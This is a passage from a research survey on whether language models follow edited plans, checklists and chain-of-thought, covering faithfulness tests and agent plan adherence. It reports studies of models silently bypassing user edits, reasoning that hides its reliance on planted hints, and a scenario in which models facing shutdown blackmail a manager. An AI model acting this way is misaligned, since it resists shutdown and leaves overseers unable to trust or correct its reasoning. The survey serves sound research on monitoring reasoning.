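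The third remedy, preference training, used pairs of replies to train models to prefer the reply that followed an edited structure over the one that kept the original answer. F_both for Qwen-3 8B rose from 52% to 73% on RiceChem, the largest gain from this training, but on AVeriTeC it did not improve.

| Benchmark | F_own, before → after training (%) | F_both, before → after (%) | Edits followed after initial agreement, before → after (%) |
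|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63 → 86 | 52 → 73 | 83 → 85 |
| AVeriTeC | 72 → 93 | 31 → 29 | 43 → 31 |
| TabFact | 28 → 33 | 19 → 26 | 68 → 79 |
| CRUXEval | 55 → 60 | 30 → 37 | 55 → 62 |

On RiceChem, the trained model agreed with its own checklist much more often, but where it agreed, it was hardly more likely than before to follow an edit (last column). It had mostly learned to turn a checklist into a grade. Llama 3.1 8B's F_both on RiceChem barely rose, from 27% to 29%.

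### Inability or bypass?

A model can fail to follow an edit through inability or bypass. In inability, it uses the edited structure but applies the rule wrongly, for example by counting six True items as five. In bypass, it takes its answer from the original question instead. Giving the model a calculator fixes inability, but bypass would remain even if the model's arithmetic were perfect.

Somov and colleagues conclude that the gap is "largely computational", meaning mostly inability, because it nearly disappears when a tool applies the rule. For code traces, however, they take the same disappearance as confirmation of "active bypass rather than computational inability". The tool experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict its result. The tool spares the model the calculation, but it also removes the model's chance to give its own answer, so the model only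 has to copy the structure. The model's success shows that it can read and reproduce an edited checklist, but it is little evidence of why the model gave a different answer when it was free to.

The study's other results are more informative, and they suggest that the causes of failure vary by benchmark. On RiceChem, inability explains most of the failures. Models disagreed with edited checklists only slightly more often than with their own, and training helped mainly by improving agreement with the model's own checklist.

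On AVeriTeC, some models were clearly bypassing the checklist. With the strongest prompt, Qwen-3 32B's verdicts matched 84% of edited checklists, up from 60%, while the match with its own checklists stayed at about 85%. Telling a model to obey a checklist does not teach it how to apply one, so it must already have been able to. The trained version of Qwen-3 8B is further evidence of bypassing. With only two possible verdicts, a model that couldn't apply the rule and guessed would have matched about half of the edited checklists. In cases where this model's verdict had matched its own checklist, it followed 31% of the edits, so it was usually keeping its original verdict.

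Uncertainty about the rule may also have contributed on AVeriTeC. The RiceChem instructions define the grade as the number of True items. The AVeriTeC instructions only require the verdict to be based on the checklist, so the model has to infer the rule from the examples in the prompt. A "yes" answer also doesn't always support the claim. For example, if the question is whether a minister denied a report, "yes" may count against the claim.

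Bypass is the most plausible explanation for the largest Qwen model's results on code traces. The model predicted the function's output correctly 71% of the time, and a single step such as doubling 7 is easier than running the whole function. But it agreed with 16% of edited traces under the standard prompt and 15% under the one with the strongest instructions, so asking a model to stop bypassing a structure doesn't always work.

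Two additions to the experiment would separate the causes more directly. The first is to record which wrong answer the model gives. If the edited trace implies 14, an answer of 8 suggests bypass, while 15 suggests a slip in the calculation. This would not help on AVeriTeC, where there are only two possible verdicts. The second is to remove the original question and give the model only the edited structure and the rule. A model that counts a checklist correctly on its own, but gives a different grade when also given the student's work, can apply the rule but is bypassing the checklist.

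### Should a model obey a false edit?

The damaging edits are mistakes that the researchers deliberately inserted. If an edit falsely states that y = 7 and the model answers 8, the model has given the function's true output, but the researchers count this as a failure. Arguably, a good model should reject the edit.

Other research treats departing from written reasoning as a skill. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted wrong or irrelevant reasoning into the thinking of models with up to 70 billion parameters and measured how well they recovered. The models could usually recognize irrelevant reasoning when asked about it, but often continued with it when it appeared in their own thinking. A model that follows whatever appears in its reasoning is also easier to attack. When the researchers hid harmful requests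 in the inserted text, the smallest models were the least likely to comply.

Whether a silent recovery is a fault depends on what the written steps are for. Barez and colleagues count it as unfaithful when a model writes an error and then reaches the right answer anyway, because a reader who followed the steps would reach a different answer. That is a reasonable objection if the steps are meant to explain the answer, but the answer is still correct. Such recoveries are also common. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about supplied documents, found that 49.5% of reasoning traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. In some, the model had used memorized knowledge, and in others it had noticed the problem and corrected itself.

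An editable plan is useful only if the model follows it. Suppose a chemistry teacher reads the checklist, disagrees with one item and changes it to False. If the grade stays at 7, the model has ignored the change without any notice, and the checklist gives a false impression of control. The same problem can arise when someone edits a model's reasoning to redirect it. *Thought Editing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends inserting text into the reasoning as a simple way to correct a model's course partway through a task, but this can't work if the model ignores the inserted text.

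The objection also applies only to the damaging edits. A good model has no reason to reject a correction, yet models followed corrections less often than damaging edits. FROST, the entity-list summarizer, likewise restored some entities that researchers had deleted from its plans for not appearing in the source article.

Much of the conflict comes from how the edits reached the model. Under the standard prompt, an altered checklist appeared as the model's own work, so the model had no way to tell a teacher's decision from a mistake. The stronger prompts told it that someone might have changed the structure and which source to trust, and a model that still keeps its original answer after that is disobeying an instruction. (The location of an edit can also mislead a model. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, found that closed commercial models, whose reasoning they could not edit directly,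 often treated inserted reasoning as something the user had written.)

A model could also reject an edit openly. *RFEval* counts an answer that departs from the inserted reasoning as consistent only if the model identifies the specific flaw that led it to change course. In Somov and colleagues' design, the model could not raise such an objection because it had to write only the grade or verdict. Allowing one extra sentence would show whether the model had noticed the conflict.

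Scoring that sentence would take some care. Jia and Mu used a language model to separate silent bypass from open correction, and the share of recoveries it classified as silent ranged from 4% to 89% depending on its instructions. Two people who checked a sample of 500 continuations agreed 97% of the time, so the distinction is clear enough for human readers.

The case for following a user's edits is stronger for outlines than for code traces. A user who replaces the trams with the 1998 exhibition in an outline for a history of Lisbon is deciding what to include, and is entitled to do so. The objection applies when an edit states something false, such as the wrong year for the earthquake. The model would then serve the user better by openly correcting the error than by following it or silently ignoring it. The study's most reliable remedy, using a program to count the True items on a checklist,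 is unavailable for outlines because no fixed rule turns an outline into a chapter.

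## Tests taken from chain-of-thought research

Research on chain-of-thought faces much the same problem as research on outlines. A model writes several sentences of reasoning before it answers a question, and usually no simple rule determines the answer from that reasoning. Researchers therefore shorten, damage or blank out the reasoning, or mislead the model beforehand, and check whether the answer changes. Each of these tests has a counterpart for plans.

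### Truncation, errors and filler

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran several such tests on a model with 175 billion parameters in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The model answered multiple-choice questions from eight datasets, writing an average of four sentences of reasoning before each answer. Researchers still use the tests, though the model is long out of date.

In the truncation test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and had the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after four, the last three sentences did not change its answer. In the error test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there.

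One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. It asked what share of the population has at least four, which is 7.2%. When a mistake in the reasoning changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%. That was not an option, so the model chose 4.67%, although the nearest option was 7.2%, the correct answer. If it had chosen 7.2%, the test would have recorded no effect, even though the mistake had changed the calculation.

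Lanham and colleagues summarized each test with a score that is 0 if the answer never changes and rises towards 1 as the answer depends on more of the reasoning.

| Questions | Truncation score | Error score | Change in accuracy from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
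| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

The reasoning changed over 60% of the answers in algebra and under 10% in easy science. How often it changed answers did not depend on whether it improved accuracy. On LogiQA, for example, it often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy. A plan could likewise change a text greatly without making it better.

A test that records only whether the answer changed misses smaller effects. *LIFT* (2025) uses a graded version of the truncation test. For a question *q*, an answer *a* and reasoning steps r₁ to rₙ, the influence of step *i* and everything after it is:

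sᵢ = log p(a | q, r₁, …, rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

This value is positive if the later steps make the model more confident in its answer, even if they don't change it. Truncation also adds no foreign text that might confuse the model.

To apply the test to a plan, an experimenter could cut an outline of ten items after the fifth and have the model write the whole text. For each item *k* from six to ten, the effect of the missing part is:

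eₖ = P(text covers k | full outline) − P(text covers k | first five items)

If eₖ is close to zero, the model would have covered the item anyway, as with the earthquake in the Lisbon example. The experimenter would have to fix the length of the text, because a model may stop writing once it has used up a short outline, and the later items would then be missing because the text was too short to include them.

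The error test corresponds to replacing an outline item. In Lanham and colleagues' version, the model also rewrites all the reasoning after the mistake. If a model rewrote the rest of an outline this way, it could undo the edit before starting on the text, so a test of how the edit affects the text should keep the other items fixed.

In the filler test, replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy on any task, so the model was not simply benefiting from more computation before the answer. The result applies to a 2023 model that had not learned to use filler, unlike the small model that benefited from Wang and colleagues' uninformative planning tokens.

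A filler outline would have the same length and layout as a real one but no specific content, with items such as "Introduce the subject" and "Develop the main themes". If texts written from it are as good as those written from real outlines, the benefit comes from having an outline at all and not from what it contains.

### Planting a hint

The hint test changes the question but does not edit the model's reasoning. In a well-known 2023 version by Turpin and colleagues, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt had the same letter. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for new questions too, which lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, and that the models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, the prompt stated an answer. The reasoning mentioned using it about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet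 and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In their main experiments, with three small models, the usual test classified at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful in every setting. When they replaced that reasoning with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, so some of the reasoning had affected the answers without mentioning the hint.

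They also had the models reason about the same question many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts by Gemma 3 4B mentioned it was close to 90%. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that single attempts leave things out for brevity. But anything a model does occasionally will turn up in enough attempts. If it mentions the hint with probability *p* each time, the chance of at least one mention in *k* attempts is:

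1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.13 and k = 16, the chance that at least one attempt reveals the hint is 0.89, but a person who reads only one attempt would still miss it 87% of the time. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was metadata or a mark beside an option.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a hint that the model's reasoning never mentions affects the answer through that reasoning or independently of it. For each of 40 questions on which a hint made a wrong answer more likely, they chose reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then deleted the hint from the question, gave the model the opening sentences of that reasoning, and sampled 100 continuations.

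The more sentences Macar and colleagues kept, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, even though its input no longer contained the hint. The increase was usually gradual. They conclude that the hint had biased many small choices in the reasoning, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often with a hint.

The same method would work for an outline. Suppose a user asks for a history of Lisbon and mentions that they love old trams. The outline doesn't list trams, but the text includes a page about them. The experimenter could delete the remark and have the model write from the same outline. If trams still appear more often than they do with outlines written without the remark, the remark influenced the text through the outline, perhaps through an item such as "Getting around a city of hills".

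### Reasoning models and altered drafts

Reasoning models write much longer drafts than Lanham and colleagues' model did, and often try several approaches before settling on one. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested six such models on difficult science questions (GPQA) and general facts from MMLU. In one experiment, they changed the conclusion at the end of a finished draft and counted how often the model's answer agreed with the new conclusion.

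| Model | Agreement on GPQA (%) | Agreement on MMLU facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-32B, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 | 40.8 | 81.8 |
| OR1, which is R1-32B after reinforcement learning | 29.9 | 49.6 |
| QwQ-32B, also trained by reinforcement learning | 19.5 | 13.4 |

Some of the disagreement arises after the draft is complete, when a model may write a short explanation before answering. Making the models answer immediately changed about 30% of the GPQA answers for four of the six models, and about half for the smallest. In one case the draft ended with B, and the model answered B when it had to answer immediately but A when it could explain itself first. An outline can lose its influence in the same way if the model reconsiders the content while writing.

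In another experiment, Xiong and colleagues inserted a step into the middle of the draft that relabelled the options, for example by changing A to B. A model passed if it followed the new labels to the matching answer, or openly rejected the change and kept its original answer. QwQ's pass rate on GPQA depended on how the step was presented. It was 40% when the step read like ordinary forward reasoning and 69% when it read like a second look at the question.

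Han and colleagues ran a larger test, with 7,186 problems and twelve open models. They started each model's reasoning with a flawed argument for a wrong answer and compared the result with the model's normal output. A model passed if both outputs were consistent from reasoning to answer and the flawed argument changed the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer. The models failed in 49.7% of cases, mostly because the output with the flawed argument was inconsistent. For example, some models returned to their original view without identifying what was wrong with the argument.

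A model that points out the inserted mistake and returns to its original answer passes Xiong and colleagues' test but fails under Han and colleagues' formula, because its conclusion has not changed. Some of the 49.7% may therefore be models that openly corrected the mistake, as a careful reader would want.

Han and colleagues reported pass rates of 24% for programming, 28% for mathematics and 70% for legal questions. A mathematical error has to be fixed before the solution can work, whereas a legal argument can often support either side. Most choices about what to include in an article or a story are more like the legal questions, so the low scores in mathematics may overstate how readily a model would abandon an outline.

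Reinforcement learning after ordinary fine-tuning lowered the pass rate of MiMo-7B from 60% to 46% and that of Olmo 3 7B from 61% to 51%. Such training mainly rewards the correct answer and the right format, so a model gets the reward whether or not its answer follows from its reasoning. Rewarding a writing model only for the quality of the finished text could likewise make it follow its outlines less closely.

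When Jia and Mu corrupted single steps in a model's reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B gave a wrong answer in 12% to 66% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 3% to 17% for a DeepSeek model of similar size trained for reasoning. In Gemma 2 9B, early errors did more damage than late ones (33.5% against 22.5%), partly because more steps remained for them to affect.

None of these three studies edited the reasoning of the strongest commercial models. The largest model they edited has 120 billion parameters.

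### Edits the model could have written itself

In most of these experiments, a person or another model wrote the replacement text. Macar and colleagues suspected that a model responds less to such text than to text it might have produced itself. They call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy otherwise.

The researchers used a fictional scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant and learns that a manager is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models sometimes respond by blackmailing the manager. In a second scenario, models may act as whistleblowers and expose private information. The researchers took reasoning from these scenarios and inserted a sentence meant to discourage the behaviour, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern.

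For off-policy edits, the researchers wrote sentences by hand or took them from another model's reasoning or a different run of the same model. For on-policy edits, they had the model continue from the chosen point many times and picked a sentence with the intended meaning.

The off-policy sentences barely changed how often the model ended up blackmailing or whistleblowing. The resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The two kinds of sentence differed far less in their immediate effects. For the text right after the insertion, the table shows how often the model's plan changed and how often the insertion had no visible effect.

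| Source of the sentence | Plan changed, blackmail (%) | Plan changed, whistleblowing (%) | No effect, blackmail (%) | No effect, whistleblowing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 64.7 | 78.5 | 24.5 | 14.0 |
| Another model | 64.2 | 70.5 | 26.1 | 25.7 |
| Same model, different run | 62.0 | 77.8 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| Resampled at that point | 67.4 | 87.4 | 11.4 | 7.1 |

In the blackmail scenario, a handwritten sentence changed the next part of the plan nearly as often as a resampled one, but it rarely changed the model's final action. Presumably the model soon returned to its earlier course. A test of an outline edit should therefore measure the edit's effect on the end of the text as well as on the passage where it first applies.

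Resampled sentences may also work better because they are more relevant. In one example, the model had written that only the manager's passcode could start the shutdown. The researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this," and the model carried on discussing the manager's access. It is unclear what the inserted sentence was meant to cast doubt on. A sentence the model writes at that point is more likely to refer to something specific.

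A model may be able to disregard an edit without noticing it. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that reasoning models were only modestly accurate at detecting changes to chains of thought, and were about as accurate with their own reasoning as with another model's.

If plans behave like reasoning in this respect, handwritten edits will understate how much a model's own plans influence its texts. An on-policy edit to the Lisbon outline would keep the first two items and have the model rewrite the third until it chose the 1998 exhibition instead of the trams. If the model chooses the exhibition with probability *q*, this takes 1/*q* attempts on average, or 50 attempts when *q* is 2%. Some edits would be too rare to obtain this way.

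However, users' edits are usually off-policy, because users correct an outline when they want something the model did not propose. Handwritten edits are therefore the right way to test whether such corrections work, even if their effect is weak. This test is misleading only as evidence of how the model uses its own plans.

Off-policy plans can also be very effective if the model has been trained to follow them, as FROST was with its oracle lists. The reasoning models in *Thought Branches* had no comparable training with inserted sentences.

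### What an edit leaves in place

An edit can also fail because the old content survives elsewhere. Macar and colleagues often found that when they removed a sentence from the reasoning, the model wrote something equivalent a few sentences later. They measured how many times they had to resample before an idea stayed out, and then compared the outcomes with and without it. If *p* is the distribution of outcomes when the idea is present and *p′* the distribution when it never returns, its importance is:

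D(p′ ‖ p) = Σₐ p′(a) · log [p′(a) / p(a)]

An idea's importance is zero when removing it makes no difference. Sentences about the model's own survival were easy to remove and had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the manager with a threat, were harder to remove and had higher importance. This method risks selection bias, because the runs in which an idea never returns may have been heading for a different outcome anyway.

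*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gives a clear example of content surviving an edit. The researchers edited an agent's reasoning about whether it could move a file, so that a file described as locked was now described as unlocked, or the reverse. The edit shifted measurements of the model's internal state and, for locked files, made the move command more likely. But in tests of two models, with 42 and 30 pairs of cases, it changed whether the agent moved the file in only one pair. The agent seems to have acted on the conclusions it had drawn from the original statement, which were still in the reasoning.

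*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports the opposite result for a navigation model. The researchers reversed the direction in the conclusion, so the reasoning remained plausible but recommended the wrong way. The model's performance fell sharply, about as far as when they replaced the reasoning altogether. This edit was off-policy too, but it changed the statement that the next decision most directly depended on.

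A book plan can mention the same event in the chapter summary, the list of scenes and the notes on a character. If only the summary is changed, the old event may still appear in the chapter even though the model is following the plan closely. A fair test has to change every mention of the event.

### Controls from image generation

Xu and colleagues, whose image study also tested colours and numbers, used controls that would also work in tests of text. Their main prompts describe a subject without naming it, such as a bird that embodies French heritage, so the generator has to infer what to draw. A passage written beforehand can supply the name. The table shows how much different passages improved the images, on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with no passage.

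| Passage | BAGEL | T2I-R1 | Qwen3-8B with SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler as long as the system's own plan | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| The system's own plan | +0.40 | +0.27 | +0.18 |
| One sentence naming the subject, from Qwen3-8B | +0.34 | +0.41 | +0.30 |
| The benchmark's correct description | +0.64 | +0.76 | +0.41 |

Filler either had no effect or slightly lowered the score, so the length of the passage did not cause the improvement. One sentence naming the subject and a few details did as well as a complete plan, although for BAGEL the sentence averaged 30 words and the plan 131. The sentence looks better than the plan in two columns, but a second automatic judge found almost no difference. BAGEL's own short answer naming the subject improved the score by 0.33 when it was correct and by 0.05 when it was wrong.

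The study also identified a failure that could easily be mistaken for bypass, in which SDXL never receives the end of the plan. Its text encoder reads only the first 77 tokens of its input, and 93% of the plans were longer than that. Cutting the plans to 75 tokens left 272 of 286 images byte-for-byte identical. In a separate test, moving a sentence about an object's colour behind 71 words of padding reduced the share of images with that colour from 67% to 20%, about the same as without the sentence.

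Xu and colleagues also moved details from the plan to the user's prompt. When the prompt asked for exactly two objects, BAGEL produced two 43% of the time, compared with 18% when neither the prompt nor the plan gave a number. The generator had trouble counting wherever the instruction appeared, so the plan was not the main obstacle.

These results apply only partly to text. An image generator has to translate a plan from words into pictures, and in a system like SDXL the plan also passes through a separate encoder that accepts only short inputs. A language model can write the plan and the text with the same network and refer back to any word of the plan while writing. The scores in the table also depended mostly on drawing the right subject, so one sentence could hold nearly everything that affected them, but a plan that short could not specify the events of a twenty-chapter novel.

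The controls used in chain-of-thought research apply more widely than its results. A study of outlines could compare the full outline with filler of the same length, with a one-sentence summary, and with the same items placed in the user's request. If the model omits an item even when the user asks for it directly, the outline is not the cause of the omission.

### Where plans and reasoning differ

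If an experimenter edits the seventh item of a ten-item outline, they can check whether the seventh part of the resulting text changes and whether the edit also affects the other nine. With a multiple-choice question, they can check only whether the one answer changes.

The ten results are not independent, though. A model that starts repeating itself may miss every remaining item at once. If ρ is the correlation between items in the same text, then *n* texts with *m* items each are worth about this many independent observations:

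nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a test uses 50 texts with ten items each, and results from the same text have a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure), the 500 results provide about as much information as 135 independent ones. Xu and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by averaging over the images for each prompt before estimating the uncertainty.

Revision is also harder to judge in a text. When a model revises a conclusion while reasoning, the revision is part of the reasoning, and the answer should agree with the latest conclusion. A novelist may have a good reason to drop a planned scene, but nothing in the novel records the decision. A writing system could update its outline whenever the plan changes, and researchers could compare the text with the latest version. The system would have to make each update before writing the affected passage. Otherwise it could write anything, revise the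 outline to match, and achieve perfect adherence.

The most important difference is in what dependence on the written text proves. A model may need its written reasoning to reach an answer even if that reasoning does not describe how it got there. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a proposal by Levy and colleagues to treat chain-of-thought as "externalized computational state", which is closer to working notes than to an explanation. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation containing the value 0.8, which led to 4, but an analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to get 0.8. Changing the 0.8 might well change the answer, even though the derivation misrepresents how the model reached it. Conversely, Jia and Mu point out that written reasoning can accurately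 describe a model's internal computation even if editing the words has no effect on the answer.

For a model to follow a plan, its text only has to depend on what the plan states, so truncation and editing are more direct tests of plans than of explanations. But the text has to depend on the plan's meaning, not just its exact words. Lanham and colleagues checked this for reasoning by having another model paraphrase it, and accuracy stayed nearly the same. In Xu and colleagues' study, paraphrasing the plan reduced the share of T2I-R1's images with the planned colour by 37 percentage points, compared with 10 for BAGEL. A user who rewords such a plan could weaken its effect without changing its meaning.

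## Plans that software agents declare before acting

A software agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a web browser or a program that edits files. It usually works in a loop, writing reasoning, making a tool call or sending a message, and reading the result before choosing its next action. Many agents write a plan before the loop starts, and the plan stays in the model's input while the agent acts. A log records every action in order, so researchers can compare the actions with the plan step by step.

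### Matching actions to planned steps

In one run from Oota and colleagues, an agent in a simulated house planned six steps: go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. The log shows that it completed all six in seven actions, because it tried one countertop before taking the mug from another. The extra visit doesn't count as a departure from the plan.

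Missing or reordered steps make scoring harder. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, scored 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, which repairs software. Its developers supply the plan: read the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The overall score combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

compliance = (coverage · order · fidelity)^(1/3)

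Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear in the log, and order is the share whose first appearances follow the planned sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds kinds of work that are not in the plan.

One agent completed all four phases but reproduced the bug before reading the code, and it didn't fix the bug. Three of the four phases were in sequence, so if it added nothing else, it scored 0.75^(1/3), or 0.91. Another agent read the code, patched it and stopped, also without fixing the bug. It scored 0.5 for both coverage and order, and 0.63 overall.

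### Plans that agents write themselves

Oota and colleagues' September 2026 study covers plans that agents write for themselves. It tested three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) on text-based household tasks (ALFWorld), website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified). Each agent wrote a plan and then acted in the ordinary agent loop, with nothing forcing it to follow the plan. A rule-based program checked whether the log contained every checkable step in the planned order, allowing extra actions in between. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed.

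| Benchmark | DeepSeek | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

This is a strict test, since a run fails if it misses a single step. Longer plans therefore fail more often even if the agent is equally reliable at every step. In Qwen's Mind2Web runs, a constant 77% chance of carrying out each step would explain nearly all of the decline:

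| Steps in the plan | Runs that passed (%) | Expected at 77% per step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| 6–7 | 17.9 | 18.3 |
| 8–10 | 8.6 | 9.5 |

(The expected values use the middle of each range.) This differs from the falling scores in generated books, where each chapter had its own rating. On ALFWorld, Qwen's pass rate fell faster, from 36.5% to 9.5% to 1.2%, so individual steps in longer plans must also have been less likely to succeed. Harder tasks or the limit of 24 actions may have contributed.

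The percentages are approximate. When two people checked 100 of the household logs, they agreed on only 71% of them. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35. The program agreed with each of them about as well, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34.

The researchers also had a language model judge adherence on a scale from 0 to 3, using a method adapted from *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025). A score of 3 means that the agent completed nearly all the important steps, 2 most of them, 1 a small portion, and 0 that it did not meaningfully follow the plan. The judge must base its score on evidence from the agent's actions or their results, and disregard the plan's quality and whether the task succeeded. If the agent explicitly revises the rest of its plan, the judge uses the revised version.

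### Does adherence go with success?

The paper's tables report adherence as the share of planned steps completed, not as scores from 0 to 3. The figures come from three programs that pass the plan to the model in different ways. One keeps the plan fixed, one can revise it after each step, and one divides the task into subgoals and smaller steps. The table gives DeepSeek's results in percent.

| Program | ALFWorld, steps completed | ALFWorld, tasks solved | SWE-bench, steps completed | SWE-bench, tasks solved |
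|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 87.1 | 55.6 | 29.7 | 37.2 |
| Revisable plan | 100.0 | 63.3 | 100.0 | 39.5 |
| Subgoals | 81.2 | 84.0 | 16.3 | 44.2 |

On both benchmarks, the program with the lowest adherence solved the most tasks. The programs also differ in other ways, so this doesn't mean that ignoring a plan helps. The subgoal plans for SWE-bench averaged nearly 14 steps, while the revisable plans averaged fewer than four. One subgoal plan included running the tests, which the experiment's setup blocked.

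A better comparison would show whether, among runs of the same program, those with higher adherence succeeded more often. Oota and colleagues don't report this, but they do report that plan quality's correlation with success on ALFWorld was never stronger than 0.18.

Liu and colleagues found higher compliance in runs that fixed the bug, but an easy bug could make both compliance and success more likely. Their experiments that changed the plan show more clearly that the plan affected the agents' work. Success fell when they removed the standard plan, fell further when they substituted a poor one, and rose when they repeated the standard plan every five steps. Removing the plan could reveal only part of its influence, however, because agents without it fell back on routines from their training that partly overlapped with it.

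### When the plan matches the default

Li, Ning and Kong (2026) studied this problem in *The Default Trap*. Suppose a customer wants to change order A and cancel order B, and the agent can look up either one first. The figures below are invented and represent 100 runs in each condition.

| Plan | Looks up A first | Looks up B first |
|---|---|---|
| "Start with A" | 95 | 5 |
| No plan | 90 | 10 |
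| "Start with B" | 5 | 95 |

Removing the A plan lowers the share of runs that start with A from 95% to 90%. Someone who ran only this test might conclude that the agent hardly uses its plan. But removing the B plan lowers the share that start with B from 95% to 10%, and replacing one plan with the other moves 90 runs in 100. In symbols:

R_A = P(A | plan A) − P(A | no plan) = 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05

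R_B = P(B | plan B) − P(B | no plan) = 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85

D = P(A | plan A) − P(A | plan B) = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90

When the agent always starts with A or B, D = R_A + R_B. The agent's default choice limits how large an effect each removal test can show. If an agent chooses A 90% of the time without a plan, a plan that recommends A can raise that rate by at most ten percentage points. Similarly, a plan to cover the earthquake can have little effect on the writer of the Lisbon history, who would cover it anyway.

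Li and colleagues ran this test on 160 customer-service and office tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini. The two plans differed only in the part that set the priority. In the retail tasks, Luna chose A in 90.9% of runs with the A plan, 84.9% with no plan and 0.3% with the B plan. Across both models and all three groups of tasks, removing the A plan changed how often the models chose A by 6 to 24 percentage points, while replacing it with the B plan changed this by 67 to 99 points.

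In individual cases, an agent's actions could still match its plan without being guided by it. In a hotel task, Luna looked up prices first in all five runs, whether the plan put prices first, put ratings first or was absent. Someone who saw only the runs with the prices-first plan would have recorded perfect adherence.

The researchers then changed the default just by reversing the list of the customer's orders or reservations in 40 retail and airline cases. Without a plan, the share of runs that chose A, originally the first item, fell by 63.3 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of task. For Luna in retail, that share fell from 96.7% to zero. As a result, the effect of removing the A plan rose from 3.3 to 100 percentage points, and the effect of removing the B plan fell from 100 to zero.

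Luna responded to the plans equally strongly in both orders, with switching plans having an effect of 96.7 to 100 points. A removal test in one direction could therefore have made its plan seem essential or useless, depending on how the list was sorted.

### One sentence or the whole plan?

In a further study of 60 cases, Li and colleagues tested which part of a plan matters by comparing the full plans with only the sentence that set the priority. In retail and airline tasks, switching that one sentence changed how often the models chose A by 86.7 to 100 points, and switching the full plans changed it by 80 to 100. The sentence's effect on how often they chose B was sometimes slightly smaller, but at least 81.7 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash was an exception in the office tasks, where switching the sentence changed how often it chose A by only 25 points.

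The rest of the plan therefore contributed little to the agent's first choice, and it sometimes weakened the effect of the priority sentence. For GPT-5.4 mini in retail tasks, the effect on choosing B was 90 points with the priority sentence alone and 80 with the full plan. The rest of the plan could also change the agent's default choice. When a neutral reminder replaced the priority, the surrounding text raised the same model's choice of A in airline tasks by 26.7 points.

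But these tests usually stopped at the first relevant lookup, before most of the plan could have any effect. The hotel plan, for example, went on to specify a price limit and a calendar reminder for April 25. An experimenter could test whether the agent uses the reminder instruction by changing the date in the plan and checking whether the calendar entry changes. Removing the date would be a weaker test if the user's request also contained it, because the agent could take the date from the request.

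Li and colleagues also let agents work through 40 tasks to the end under each plan and with no plan. Success rates with a plan ranged from 19.4 points lower to 8.3 points higher than without one, and none of the differences in the retail and airline tasks was clearly distinguishable from zero. This is unsurprising, because the plans differed mainly in which of two useful lookups came first.

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, tested whether a plan keeps affecting a model after the model's first action. They gave Llama 3.1 70B two histories with the same actions and observations, one with the plan and one without it. The difference between the model's hidden states fell from 0.453 before the first action after the plan to 0.110 before the second, where 0 means the states point in the same direction. But the shared actions and reasoning came from a run with the plan, so both histories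 soon contained traces of it. In an exploratory test with Qwen3, the difference grew.

In a separate test, deleting older messages reduced success on household tasks from 56.7% to 22.0%. Keeping the plan while deleting the other messages did not help, and success was 20.7%. The agent apparently also needed a record of what it had already done and seen.

### Silent departures and announced revisions

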